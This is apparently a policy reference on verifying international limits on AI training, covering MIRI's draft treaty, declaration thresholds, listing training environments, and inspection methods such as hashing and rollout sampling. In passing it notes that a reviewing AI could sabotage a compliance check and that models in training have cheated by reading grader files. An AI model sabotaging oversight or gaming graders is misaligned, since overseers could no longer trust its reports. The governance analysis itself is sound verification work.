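The lower threshold roughly matches what the largest cluster allowed outside monitored buildings could do in a week. That cluster has the power of 16 H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each is rated at 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and a week has 604,800 seconds:

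16 × 989 × 10¹² × 604,800 ≈ 9.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

At full speed, the cluster would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days. Chips rarely run at their full rated speed, but Scher and colleagues get the same answer by assuming that the chips use 8-bit operations, which are twice as fast, and run at half their rated speed. Reaching 10²⁴ would take two years. The cluster limit is meant to make a banned run impractically slow on undeclared chips, although the team acknowledges that authorities probably could not reliably find clusters this small.

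The upper threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP, is a tenth of the EU's reporting threshold and below the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* estimates that a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs around a million dollars. A run at the lower threshold, 10²² FLOP, would then cost roughly $10,000, so the reporting duty would reach university groups and small start-ups.

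MIRI set its thresholds low because nobody knows how much computation it would take to produce superintelligence. It would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can measure that until a model exists. MIRI calls the thresholds a gamble and compares developers to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff somewhere ahead.

The thresholds also had to allow for better training methods. The paper used an estimate of a threefold yearly gain in efficiency and noted that recent progress looked faster. At the sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues later estimated, a run of 10²⁴ in late 2026 would match one of 6 × 10²⁴ a year earlier, so the limit would already permit models more capable than DeepSeek-R1.

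### A list of what is allowed

Above 10²² FLOP, developers could use only methods on an approved list, which the draft calls the AI Technique Whitelist. Control lists usually work the opposite way. The chemical schedules and the Wassenaar list cover items that governments want to watch, and the duties that come with listing don't apply to anything left off.

The difference between a control list and an approved list matters most when the list is out of date. Novichoks stayed off Schedule 1 for 27 months after the Salisbury attack, but a list of approved chemicals would have excluded them from the day they were invented. An approved list keeps people with dangerous inventions from benefiting from such delays, but it makes people with harmless ones wait until the list is updated.

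MIRI expects the list to contain algorithms that existed before the agreement. An inspector who found a newer algorithm in a developer's code would therefore have a reason to refuse the training run, and evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

But the list covers techniques, and the same technique can train very different systems. Comparing 16 rollouts and reinforcing the better ones is an established method that would presumably be on the list. A developer could use it to train a model that fixes calendar bugs or one that runs a company. The technical body might refuse to approve certain ways of generating environments, but it would need a separate rule about what models learn in them. It would also have to decide when a variation becomes a new technique. For example, a programmer can change a line or two of code to divide each rollout's advantage by the spread of scores in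 the group.

The technical body could change the list, but either the United States or China could veto the change. In an emergency, its Director-General could immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the permitted cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research. The change would lapse after 30 days unless both members of the Council approved it. The emergency clause does not mention the approved list, but the Director-General could probably achieve much the same by declaring a technique restricted research.

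This is far quicker than the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose changes can take 20 months to reach European law. But if the two governments disagreed, the old rule would return after a month, however dangerous the new technique was.

### Precedents and their limits

Scher and colleagues cite precedents for every article of their draft treaty. For numerical limits, they cite the 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. For limits below what states already have, they cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. For restrictions on research, they cite the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about atomic weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, and the old American controls on encryption.

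They warn that a precedent shows only that a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". Some of their own examples show the difference. North Korea refused a special inspection, and the United States largely gave up its encryption controls in 2000.

The draft also borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention and shortens the wait, requiring a state to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Under the Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless a large majority objects. The draft instead requires every Council member to approve an inspection, and doesn't exclude the accused state from the vote. The United States or China could therefore veto an inspection on its own territory. To check on the other, each would have to rely on its intelligence agencies, which the draft explicitly allows, and on the permanent monitoring of declared chips.

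### Twenty-eight ways to check research

A ban on research is harder to verify than a limit on chips. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) listed 28 methods that might help verify a ban but did not decide which research an agreement should ban.

| Purpose | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews |
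| Monitoring declared organisations | 12 | Code review, resident auditors, record-keeping |
| Checking the use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training methods and training data |
| Limiting the spread of AI and know-how | 3 | Protecting algorithms and data from theft |

Scher considers code review one of the most useful methods. An AI would screen everything programmers write at a high-risk organisation and report only possible violations, such as a new training algorithm. This would protect trade secrets better than human readers could, and an AI could handle a million tasks. But inspectors would need proof that the company submitted all the code it ran, and they would need to trust the reviewing AI, which might make mistakes, be tricked or sabotage the check.

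He also recommends reviewing every substantial training run on monitored chips for unfamiliar methods. Researchers on a secret project might invent a better algorithm on a few hidden chips, but they would probably want a large cluster to exploit it. If they used a declared cluster, reviewers could notice that the algorithm was new. The check would fail if they had a large hidden cluster.

Inspectors of training data must confirm that the developer trained on the data it showed them, and the techniques for proving this still need work. They must then judge whether the data breaks a rule, which requires someone to define which improvements in data are forbidden. Scher suggests limiting the amount of AI-generated material, the models that may generate it or the subjects it covers. His example is a 5% cap on computer code in the training data, meant to prevent models from becoming able to do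 AI research.

A limit on subjects could be adapted to a tool-only rule, for instance by allowing medical tasks but not running a business. A limit on AI-generated material would work badly for environments because every rollout is AI-generated text. A strict limit would therefore restrict reinforcement learning itself.

A less demanding option is for a company to keep its meeting notes, code changes and records of what its chips had run, and show inspectors a selection on request. Scher thinks developers would accept this more easily than resident auditors, but that it would provide weaker evidence. One version adds a cryptographically signed ledger of the company's code, which would make later alterations detectable. This suits environments that change every few days, because the company could record each version without asking inspectors to read it.

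Pre-registration would require researchers to submit their plans before starting work. Its main benefit is to prevent accidental violations. It also removes an excuse, because anyone caught doing forbidden research would either have been approved by mistake or have evaded registration. But researchers often can't predict what an experiment will lead to. For example, a plan to make a grader harder to cheat might be a safety measure and also produce a more capable agent.

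### Proposals that mention environments

Scher mentions "high-quality RL [reinforcement learning] environments" only as an example of data that companies might protect to stop valuable knowledge from spreading. He expects such protection to delay forbidden projects at first but not to provide lasting assurance.

An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, argued in September 2026 that existing US law could stop sales of American training data, including environments made by experts, to Chinese developers. It cites an industry count in which four American companies hold more than 75% of the market. If that is right, regulators would have few sellers to supervise. A control on sales would still not cover the environments that Chinese developers build themselves or generate with AI.

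Prime Intellect wants the opposite, and runs its public hub partly because it fears that open models will fall further behind if good environments remain expensive and closed. China has proposed export restrictions that would cover foundation models (large general-purpose models), AI agents, chip design and large computing clusters, according to DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026).

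As of early December 2026, no known published proposal would make developers list their training environments as such. MIRI's draft treaty comes closest because it would make them declare all code and data. But it has no categories for environments, so developers would report flight-booking tasks and AI research tasks together, and inspectors would have to sort them.

### Research freedom

Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They argue that a limit on computation alone would soon fail. At the threefold yearly rate, a model that takes 16 chips today will need only one after

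ln 16 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.5 years

Authorities would eventually have to monitor home computers, which the paper describes as wrong even if it could work. Progress can also come in jumps. The paper cites an estimate that the transformer cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

This is a strong argument that a fixed cap would not last, but it helps less in deciding which research to ban. The draft leaves that decision to a division of the technical body, which could redefine restricted research over time, so a scientist's lawful project could later be forbidden. American courts might also object. According to the paper, the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the secrecy rule for atomic weapons violates the First Amendment, because the government dropped a 1979 case against a magazine that planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb.

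Governments could also abuse the power to monitor scientists. Scher lists political repression and the suppression of legitimate research among the risks. The draft's answer is that without an agreement, control of superintelligence might rest with between one and ten people, which would threaten freedom more. That will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but a repressive government could still misuse its files on every AI researcher.

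### Secrecy between rivals

Article IV forbids inspectors to remove data or storage devices from the training site. This rule would help prevent leaks to competitors outside the United States and China, but it would do much less to keep the two countries' secrets from each other, because inspectors from both must approve each reported run. Article X also requires the technical body to give both governments everything it receives, unfiltered.

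The authors admit that verification could leak sensitive information. An inspector who leaves without a storage device can still remember how an algorithm works. Scher observes that algorithmic secrets are often small pieces of knowledge. Automated review could reduce the exposure, provided both governments trusted the software.

Member states would also have to give the technical body a register of their larger chip clusters, including locations, and update it every 90 days. Scher and colleagues see an advantage in concentrating chips, because this makes them easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. A government that feared an attack might object to such a register, much as Iran has complained about nuclear inspections.

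### Political feasibility

The authors wrote in 2025 that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to agree to a halt. They expect that to change if leaders come to believe the risk of extinction is even 10%. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that political will can appear suddenly, perhaps after a crisis or a surge of public support. These expectations explain why someone might draft a treaty in advance, but they are not evidence that governments will want to sign it.

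Waiting would also make inspection harder. The draft mainly controls training and assumes that running existing models is fairly safe. By June 2026, Scher expected AI systems to do a substantial share of AI research, and perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement took effect. Inspectors would then have to monitor what models were working on as well as how developers trained them.

Scher and colleagues do not expect states to adopt the whole agreement at once, so they sketch a path that begins with joint statements and chip tracking. The two governments would then notify each other of major training runs and exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, covering each system's purpose, abilities and hardware but not its weights or algorithms. Later, they would negotiate limits on training and test ways to verify them.

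## How a list and a threshold for training environments could be written

Regimes for controlled items differ mainly in how they describe an item and in what obliges someone to report it.

| Regime | What the list covers | How it describes an item | What triggers a report | How the list changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Toxic chemicals and their precursors | By name or chemical structure | A yearly amount at one plant | Member states agree or vote |
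| Nuclear safeguards | Nuclear material, some equipment and research | By element and enrichment, or by function | Almost any amount of material, or any listed activity | The IAEA's Board can amend the equipment list |
| Wassenaar intrusion tools | Tools for breaking into computers | By what the software does | An export, even of one copy (a licence application) | All 42 members agree, once a year |
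| US encryption notices | Encryption products and published code | By function | Exporting or posting it | The Commerce Department rewrites its rules |
| US engine software | Functions that adjust emission controls | By what they sense and change | Applying to sell a vehicle, or changing a function | The EPA rewrites its rules |
| EU AI Act | General-purpose models | By training computation | 10²⁵ FLOP | The European Commission adjusts the threshold |
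| MIRI's draft treaty | Training runs | By computation, with an approved list of methods | 10²² FLOP | A technical body decides, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |

Chemicals can be listed by name because a molecule of phosgene made today is identical to one made in 1915. Software changes too often to be listed by name, so the rules for intrusion tools, encryption and engine software describe what the software does. The triggers for reporting also differ. A chemical plant reports above a certain weight and an AI developer above a certain number of operations, while a carmaker reports every relevant function, however small. Anyone drafting a list of training environments has to choose how to describe them and then what to count.

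### Three draft entries

Suppose a start-up sells an environment called Purchasing Desk, which simulates a company's purchasing department. The model reads e-mails from staff, compares suppliers' quotes, places orders and pays invoices. The grader then checks whether the company's database looks as it would if a competent clerk had done the job. The environment comes with 200 tasks.

The three entries below are this reference's own illustrations of how a regulator could list it. No government or researcher has proposed them.

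| Basis | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Name or file hash | Purchasing Desk, version 1.4, or any file with the following hash |
| Function | Software that lets a model take ten or more actions in a row, each able to change stored data or affect another program, and that scores the result |
| Purpose | Any software that a developer uses, or intends to use, to train a model to do many kinds of work without a person approving its actions |

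A file hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different code.

The next table applies each entry to five ordinary events.

| Event | Name or hash | Function | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone renames a copy | Hash yes, name no | Yes | Yes |
| A customer replaces the 200 tasks | No | Yes | Depends on the tasks |
| A model rewrites the code | No | Yes | Yes |
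| A developer starts training on a copy it bought for testing | Yes, but testing counted too | Yes, but testing counted too | Yes, from when it plans to train |
| A developer trains a model to play a card game | No | Yes | Only if the game is meant to teach general skills |

The entry that identifies an environment by name or hash is far too narrow. Anyone can get around it by changing one character, and many developers would get around it unintentionally. In *GEM* (2025), a toolkit for training language-model agents, one short command attaches a new set of questions to an existing mathematics environment and registers the result under a new name.

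A file's hash can also change when the task in it has not. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform that runs DeepSeek's sandboxes. In one week of early 2026, the platform served about 156,000 workspaces, which hold the files for particular tasks, and 103 toolkits, such as the program through which the model works. Suppose DeepSeek packed each workspace and its toolkits into one file, and a tenth of those files contained the same toolkit. A routine upgrade of that toolkit would create about 15,600 files with new hashes but no new tasks. DeepSeek avoids this rebuilding by storing workspaces and toolkits as separate layers, so the upgrade changes only one layer. A rule that relied on hashes would have to apply them to layers too.

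Hashes are more useful inside a declaration, where they identify which version a developer used. Many developers could supply them with little extra work. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to the field, recommends saving the code's hash and the environment's version with every training run. Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes the company's public hub, which packages each environment as a separate, versioned module. But many training frameworks keep environments in subfolders of the main training code, and a laboratory that works this way has no separate item to hash.

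The functional entry, by contrast, covers too much. It applies to Purchasing Desk under any name and after any rewrite, but also to a card game in which a model plays 30 moves and gets a point for winning. There may be little in the code to distinguish the two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes OpenEnv, a common format in which a coding environment and a game use the same basic commands to start an attempt, take an action and read the current state.

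A regulator could exempt games, but a developer might then use games to teach general skills. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) trained a model on three families of computer-generated environments, in which an attempt could last 1,000 turns, and tested it on eight other families, evidently to see whether the skills would carry over. A developer could also easily get around the minimum of ten actions, because a model that writes a script of 20 commands and runs it has arguably taken only one action.

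Requiring a score leaves a different gap. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a late training stage that used prompts from the environments but not their graders. Instead, specialised "teacher" models rated every word the "student" model wrote, and the student learned to write more like them. One teacher had trained on terminal, programming and search tasks. The draft entry would cover that teacher's training but arguably not the stage that passed its skills to the student. To close the gap, the entry would have to include prompts and recorded rollouts from a listed environment.

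More detailed categories would not solve the problem of breadth. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* sorts computer-generated environments into about five kinds, mainly by how the grader checks success. Some graders run software tests, for example, and others compare a database with the expected result. These kinds could serve as headings on a list, but the heading for database checks could cover both an environment where a model only books hospital beds and one where it runs a whole purchasing department.

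The purpose entry comes closest to the aim of a tool-only rule. It excludes the card game if the developer only wants a card player, and it applies when a developer puts an old environment to a new use. Such changes are common. *CUBE* (2026) proposes a standard that would let developers package a test once and use it for testing, reinforcement learning or generating data. NVIDIA already did this with a finance environment, keeping the same tools at every stage so that the model would not meet an unfamiliar format. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) took its training rewards entirely from the outcomes of Terminal-Bench tests, which check work done by typing commands.

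A purpose entry would require developers to judge their own purposes, and they have an interest in judging them narrowly. A developer could train one model in purchasing, payroll, hiring and customer service environments and truthfully describe each one as narrow, even though together they make the training general. The entry therefore has to apply to everything a developer uses to train one model, so a complete declaration matters more than the exact wording for any one environment.

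A regulator could use each of the three descriptions for a different purpose. The functional wording would determine what developers declare, the intended purpose would determine what is illegal, and the hashes would identify versions. The Chemical Weapons Convention similarly uses generic entries to determine what must be declared and the general purpose criterion to determine what is illegal. The functional wording would still cover a lot of harmless software, but this is tolerable if the threshold is high. The Convention likewise covers plants that make unlisted organic chemicals but exempts the smaller ones.

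### What to count

Researchers already count environments in incompatible ways. *TRON* (2026), a project on visual reasoning, reports 520 training environments, each a program that generates tasks at several levels of difficulty. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* counts each generated instance as an environment, so it reports 3,300 environments from 11 families. NVIDIA describes a set of 2,847 programming problems as a single environment. A declaration threshold of 500 environments would cover the first two projects but not NVIDIA's problem set.

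Repairs to environments also complicate the count. *LegoEnv* (2026) trained a model on 1,516 prompts, 536 of which existed only because of a late round of repairs. A declaration made before that round would have correctly reported 980 prompts.

Suppose a developer has 50 templates, each of which generates 200 tasks, and replaces all 10,000 tasks every week. The yearly number of tasks is

50 × 200 × 52 = 520,000

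If the model attempts each task 16 times, that makes about 8.3 million rollouts. To estimate the computation, suppose that the model uses 10 billion parameters at a time and that an average rollout contains 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words). As a rule of thumb, generating a token takes two operations per parameter and training on it takes six:

8,320,000 × 20,000 × 10¹⁰ × 8 ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP

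| Unit | Count for the year | How the developer could lower it |
|---|---|---|
| Templates | 50 | Merge them into one program |
| Tasks in use at one time | 10,000 | Replace them more often, in smaller batches |
| Different tasks over the year | 520,000 | Replace them less often |
| Rollouts | 8.3 million | Put several jobs into one long rollout |
| Computation | 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Train less, use a smaller model or find a more efficient method |

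The number of templates is the most informative figure for a reader, since a short document can hold 50 descriptions but not 520,000 tasks. It is a poor threshold, though, because the developer decides where one template ends and the next begins. It is also a weak measure of how much a model learned. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* cites a project in which the average score roughly doubled as the number of environments rose from zero to a few hundred, then levelled off.

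Counting tasks would mostly measure how often the developer runs its task generator. An invoice for £410 and an otherwise identical one for £420 would count as two tasks, while a new kind of job would add only one. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* defines a task as a problem, an environment and a verification system. If a regulator adopted this definition and treated a change to any of the three as a new task, correcting one shared verification system could add thousands of tasks to the count.

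Rollouts have the advantage that they happen only when someone runs the model. A developer that owns a million tasks and never uses them has a count of zero. In the main reinforcement-learning stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA used batches of 8,192 rollouts, and the version it chose to build on had been through 120 of them:

8,192 × 120 = 983,040 rollouts

But rollouts vary greatly in size, and a limit on their number would count them all equally. NVIDIA later let each attempt by its agentic teacher run for up to two hours, whereas a model can answer a short mathematics question in seconds.

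Computation accounts for the length of each rollout and the size of the model. If the developer in the example switched to a model ten times as large, its computation would rise to 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, but the other counts would not change. The total should include only training in environments that meet the functional entry. Otherwise the threshold, like those in existing AI rules, could not distinguish agentic training from other training.

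A regulator would have to define this total carefully. *LegoEnv* used 64 chips to generate rollouts and another 64 to update the model, and a developer could halve its figure by reporting only the second group. The total would also have to include computation by teacher models. Better methods would steadily weaken the threshold, as they do any limit in FLOP. Even so, computation is the hardest of these units to lower on paper without doing less training. It would work best as the trigger for a declaration, which would consist mainly of the templates.

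### One level for declaring and another for inspection

India's chemical weapons authority, NACWC, notes that inspection thresholds under the Convention are generally ten times the declaration thresholds. The authority learns who is active from declarations at the lower threshold, and the higher threshold limits how many sites its inspectors have to visit.

As an illustration, a regulator could require developers to declare agentic training above 10²² FLOP a year and allow inspections above 10²³. The developer with 50 templates would have to declare its 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, but would be open to inspection only if its model were ten times as large. Reflection's main run for Beam used more than 100 million rollouts. Even if those rollouts were only as long, and the model only as large, as in the first example, the run would come to about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP and be open to inspection.

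The declarations could also require less detail below the upper level. There, a developer might describe each template in a few lines and report its computation as a range. Above that level, a developer would also keep a hash of every version and a record of which versions it used in which run. This resembles the Convention's practice of requiring less detail where the risk is lower, and only the companies best able to protect the most sensitive records would have to keep them.

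A developer could try to stay under a threshold by splitting its training between subsidiaries or across the end of a year. Adding up the totals of related companies would address the first tactic. A regulator could address the second by copying the Convention's three-year lookback period for Schedule 2 plants. A lookback period is arguably more important for AI than for chemicals, because a trained model keeps working long after its training environments are gone.

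### Small laboratories and open-source authors

At 10²² FLOP, many academic projects would have nothing to declare. *LegoEnv* ran 128 of Nvidia's H20 chips for about 34 hours. Each has a rated speed of 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the run used at most

128 × 148 × 10¹² × 34 × 3,600 ≈ 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP

*LatentGym* (2026), a study of whether models learn from one task to the next, used about 4,530 chip-hours on A100s to train 28 versions of a model. At the chips' full rated speed, that is about 5 × 10²¹ operations for all 28 versions combined. *Envs-FORGE* trained on two H800 chips, which would need more than 58 days at full speed to reach 10²² operations.

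A threshold based on the number of environments would spread the burden quite differently. *TRON* designed each of its runs for a single machine with four chips, yet its 520 environments would put it above many commercial developers.

The computation threshold would still affect some university groups. A group that ran two projects the size of *LatentGym* in a year would be close to 10²² FLOP, and four modern chips running continuously could pass that figure in a month. Such a group might have no lawyer and no record of how much computation each environment used. As with encryption, working out whether the rule applies could take longer than filling in the form. A regulator could help by publishing a calculator based on chip type and hours, and by accepting a rough upper estimate from anyone well below the upper level.

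Who has to declare also matters. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, counted more than 35 companies selling environments and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds of imitation websites to train and develop its ChatGPT agent. If sellers and buyers both declared, the authority could compare their figures, much as the OPCW compares exports with imports. But sellers' figures would include environments that customers use only for tests, and sellers often cannot say which those are. One start-up employee told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for tests by perhaps 10 or 20 to one.

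The case for putting the duty on whoever trains the model is even clearer for open-source work. A student who posts an environment online cannot know who has downloaded it or why. Requiring the student to declare each new version would be a burden, would raise the free-speech questions that American courts considered for encryption code, and would give the authority little information that isn't already on the public page. If a company then trains on that environment above the threshold, the company should declare it, and the rule should not include an exemption for public software as the Wassenaar list does. Commercial sellers could reasonably have a lighter duty to supply a standard description with each product.

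### Keeping the list current

A treaty amendment is far too slow a way to update a list of training environments. On 16 October 2018, according to the Government of Canada, three states proposed listing Novichoks. The change took effect 600 days later. In that time, the developer with 50 templates would have replaced its tasks 85 times.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett et al., 2024) compares five international security agreements and concludes that AI agreements may need to adapt quickly, with strong technical expertise inside the governing bodies. It also shows that a faster arrangement can be fragile. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a commission under START I, their treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The commission included technical experts, typically met several times a year and could hold a special session if either side asked. Both sides had to agree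 on every decision. Russia later stopped attending the equivalent commission under the New START treaty, which by January 2023 had not met for more than a year.

A regulator could reduce the need for agreement by putting only the functional definition and the thresholds in the law or treaty. Technical staff would maintain the categories and examples under that definition. When a new kind of environment appeared, they could immediately add a temporary category, which would lapse after a year unless governments confirmed it. The United States controlled satellite-imagery software in much this way. A temporary category should add a line to the declaration form without banning anything, so that a mistake by the staff creates some paperwork for developers but doesn't stop their research.

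The staff would learn about new kinds of environment mostly from developers. Large developers already need this information themselves. DeepSeek's researchers, for example, built an internal platform that tracks all their environments, checks the quality of those that agents build and exports them in standard formats. A declaration could draw on the same records. A catch-all line for "other" environments would matter more than frequent updates to the list, because without it developers would have nowhere to declare a new kind of environment.

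Delays also do less harm with a declaration list than with an approved list like the one in MIRI's draft treaty. If staff are late adding a category, they receive vague entries for a few months, but no researcher has to wait.

### Whether environments are the right thing to list

Critics can fairly ask why anyone would list environments when chips, training runs and finished models are all easier to count.

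Aguirre and MIRI would both start by registering chips. A chip register can show that a developer has enough hardware for a large training run, but neither it nor a FLOP total can show what the run was for. The register would therefore support a tool-only rule but could not enforce one.

Testing finished models would give the most direct evidence, because the rule is about what a system can do. It would also pick up skills that carried over from unrelated training, like Beam's improvement at web browsing. But testing has to wait until the model exists, and the results depend on the scaffold, which is the software around the model. An experimental version of Nemotron 3.5 Super solved 71.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, with one scaffold and 48.4% with another. A developer could submit a model with a poor scaffold and release a better scaffold later.

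Training runs fit existing laws best because there are far fewer of them than environments, and developers plan the big ones in advance. But it is hard to decide where one run ends. DeepSeek trains several versions of a model with different scaffolds, merges their weights and starts new runs from the result. NVIDIA trained several teachers from one intermediate model, then combined their skills in two further stages. If each stage counts separately, a developer can divide a large run into small ones, so a rule would have to add up everything that contributed to the final model.

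Listing environments also has a weakness that affects the other options less. A developer can acquire agentic skills without running an environment, by training on somebody else's recorded rollouts. One founder told Barber and Denain that companies behind the leaders tend to be more interested in imitating good examples than in reinforcement learning, partly because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to set up. *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) investigates how much of what a model learns can be recovered from its attempts during training, which developers typically discard. If saved rollouts can replace the original training, a company could run the environments in one country and send only the text to another.

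Environments are still useful as evidence, because people can read them to see what the developer rewarded. But they are a weak choice for the main item on a list, because the developer controls how many there are and most are harmless. It makes more sense to list the training run, use the amount of computation to decide who reports, and require an inventory of the environments and recorded rollouts that went into the model. The authority would then know which model each environment belonged to, and would have reason to question a developer that declared 10²³ FLOP of agentic training but only three small environments.

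## How inspectors could check a declaration of environments

Inspectors checking an inventory of training environments have to find out whether the developer trained on the environments it listed and whether it also trained on others. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates checking the declared uses of AI chips from checking for undeclared ones. A developer that intends to cheat will exploit the weaker check, so excellent evidence about the listed environments cannot make up for a poor search for unlisted ones.

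### Fixing the record before the run

Before training starts, the developer can send the authority a hash of each environment. The authority can't read the environment from its hash. But if the authority later asks to see Purchasing Desk, it can hash the file it receives and compare the two hashes. A match shows that the developer has not changed the file since sending the first hash.

A developer with a million tasks can hash them in pairs, hash the results in pairs, and continue until a single code is left. To prove that one task was in the original set, it has to reveal only that task and about 20 intermediate codes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) starts from a commitment of this kind and adds a cryptographic proof for every training step, so a checker can confirm that the step used the committed data without seeing the data. Such proofs are still slow. In *Training Witnesses*,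 Liu and Sharma (2026) cite just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters, a thousandth of the size assumed for the developer with 50 templates.

Developers rewrite graders during a run, so they would have to add new hashes as they went. Each new log entry can include the hash of the previous one, which makes it obvious if somebody alters an old entry. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) explains that an intact log shows that nobody changed the record afterwards, but the record may have been false when the developer wrote it. The same study found that a harmless counter and a label had given two equivalent runs different hashes, so a regulator would have to specify exactly what goes into the hash.

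### Rerunning part of the training

To connect the record with the model, an inspector can repeat some of the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed that developers hand over a transcript containing the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. The inspector loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data that supposedly came next and compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint. Chips introduce small random differences, so the two never match exactly. The test is whether this ratio is small:

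distance between the two results ÷ average distance each moved from the starting checkpoint

Rerunning everything would take as much computation as the original training, so Choi and colleagues added a test that needs less. It relies on their finding that a model briefly does unusually well on text it has just trained on. If the model shows no such improvement on the declared text, the developer probably did not train it on that text. In experiments mainly on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, checking 1% of the data added about 1.3% to the computation.

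This test is good at catching a developer that claims data it never used. It can't detect undeclared data, because the inspector has no copy to test, and reruns would miss a modest addition confined to a few stretches of the run. A tool-only rule mainly needs to catch omissions, because a developer hiding agentic training has a motive to leave environments out of its declaration and little reason to invent them.

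Liu and Sharma's method closes much of this gap. Their software records a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after every update, signs the record and replays a random 1% of the updates. The method reliably caught added data, and it made training a model with 2 billion parameters take at most 1.19 times as long.

Replaying 1% works well for text prediction, where a run has thousands of updates. Reinforcement learning can have far fewer. NVIDIA's main stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super went through 120 batches of rollouts before the version it chose. Suppose each batch led to one update and 12 of them included undeclared rollouts. The chance of replaying at least one of the 12 would be only

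1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11%

An inspector who wanted a 95% chance would have to replay about 22% of the updates.

### Random rollouts and changing tools

Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to reinforcement learning, because nobody knows the data in advance. The model writes it during the run. The developer could instead commit to the environments beforehand and to each rollout as it appears. Keeping the text would be cheap. If Reflection's 100 million rollouts averaged 20,000 tokens, at roughly four bytes each, they would take up

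100,000,000 × 20,000 × 4 = 8 × 10¹² bytes, or 8 terabytes

which fits on one large hard drive.

An inspector who picks a rollout from that log has to establish that the declared model generated it, the declared environment produced the responses, and the grader assigned the recorded score.

A model chooses its words partly at random, so running it again would produce a different rollout. The inspector can instead feed the logged text to the saved model and check that the model could have written it. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model that learned from rollouts generated on outside computers, whose owners might have submitted fakes. The developers checked the submissions with a type of hash that tolerates small numerical differences, which was much faster than generating the rollouts.

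Those differences are hard to avoid. Developers usually generate rollouts with one program and calculate updates with another. According to *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two programs give the same word different probabilities even when they load identical weights. The inspector must either accept some tolerance or require exact reproduction, which takes more computing time. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that engineers got identical answers from a model 1,000 times in a row, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. Another team reduced the slowdown to about 34% and helped extend the method to reinforcement learning.

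Tools cause a different problem because using them changes the sandbox. *Belayer* (2026), a system for recovering interrupted training, treats a rollout as valid only if the logged text matches the state of the sandbox, including its files and running programs. Repeating the model's commands may not recreate that state, and *BunshinRL* (2026) lists timing, background activity and replies from remote services as reasons.

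Saved snapshots avoid much of this. Huang and colleagues describe how an agent on DeepSeek's platform can save the changes to a sandbox's disk at any point and restore them later as a new sandbox. For the calendar bug, an inspector would need only the submitted patch, a fresh sandbox and the tests. For Purchasing Desk, the inspector could restore the final database and run the grader again. An environment that sends the model to live websites is harder to check, and the developer would have to record what the sites sent back.

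Inspectors would not have to check many rollouts. If a fraction p of the records is false, the chance that k random checks will find at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for sampling records of a data centre's traffic. With 3,200 checks, an inspector has a 96% chance of finding misreporting that affects 0.1% of records, however many records there are. In a run of 100 million rollouts, 0.1% is 100,000 rollouts.

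Some developers already examine their own logs in this way. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developer audited training every one to three days, covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions across 147 environments each time. Software searched the logs for signs of cheating, such as a model reading the grader's files. For the three best sessions in each environment, the developer also rebuilt what the model had submitted and checked what it did. An inspectorate could ask for the same records, but they would not show runs that the developer never logged.

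### A balance for computation

Inspectors can look for unlogged runs by comparing what a cluster could have done with what its owner says it did. Suppose a developer has 1,000 H100 chips, which run for 30 days at 40% of their rated speed:

1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.03 × 10²⁴ operations

If the declared runs account for 0.9 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1.25 × 10²³ are missing. That gap is about twelve times a declaration threshold of 10²² FLOP, and the developer should have to explain it. Failed runs, tests and customers' use of finished models might account for all of it, so the declaration would have to include those jobs too.

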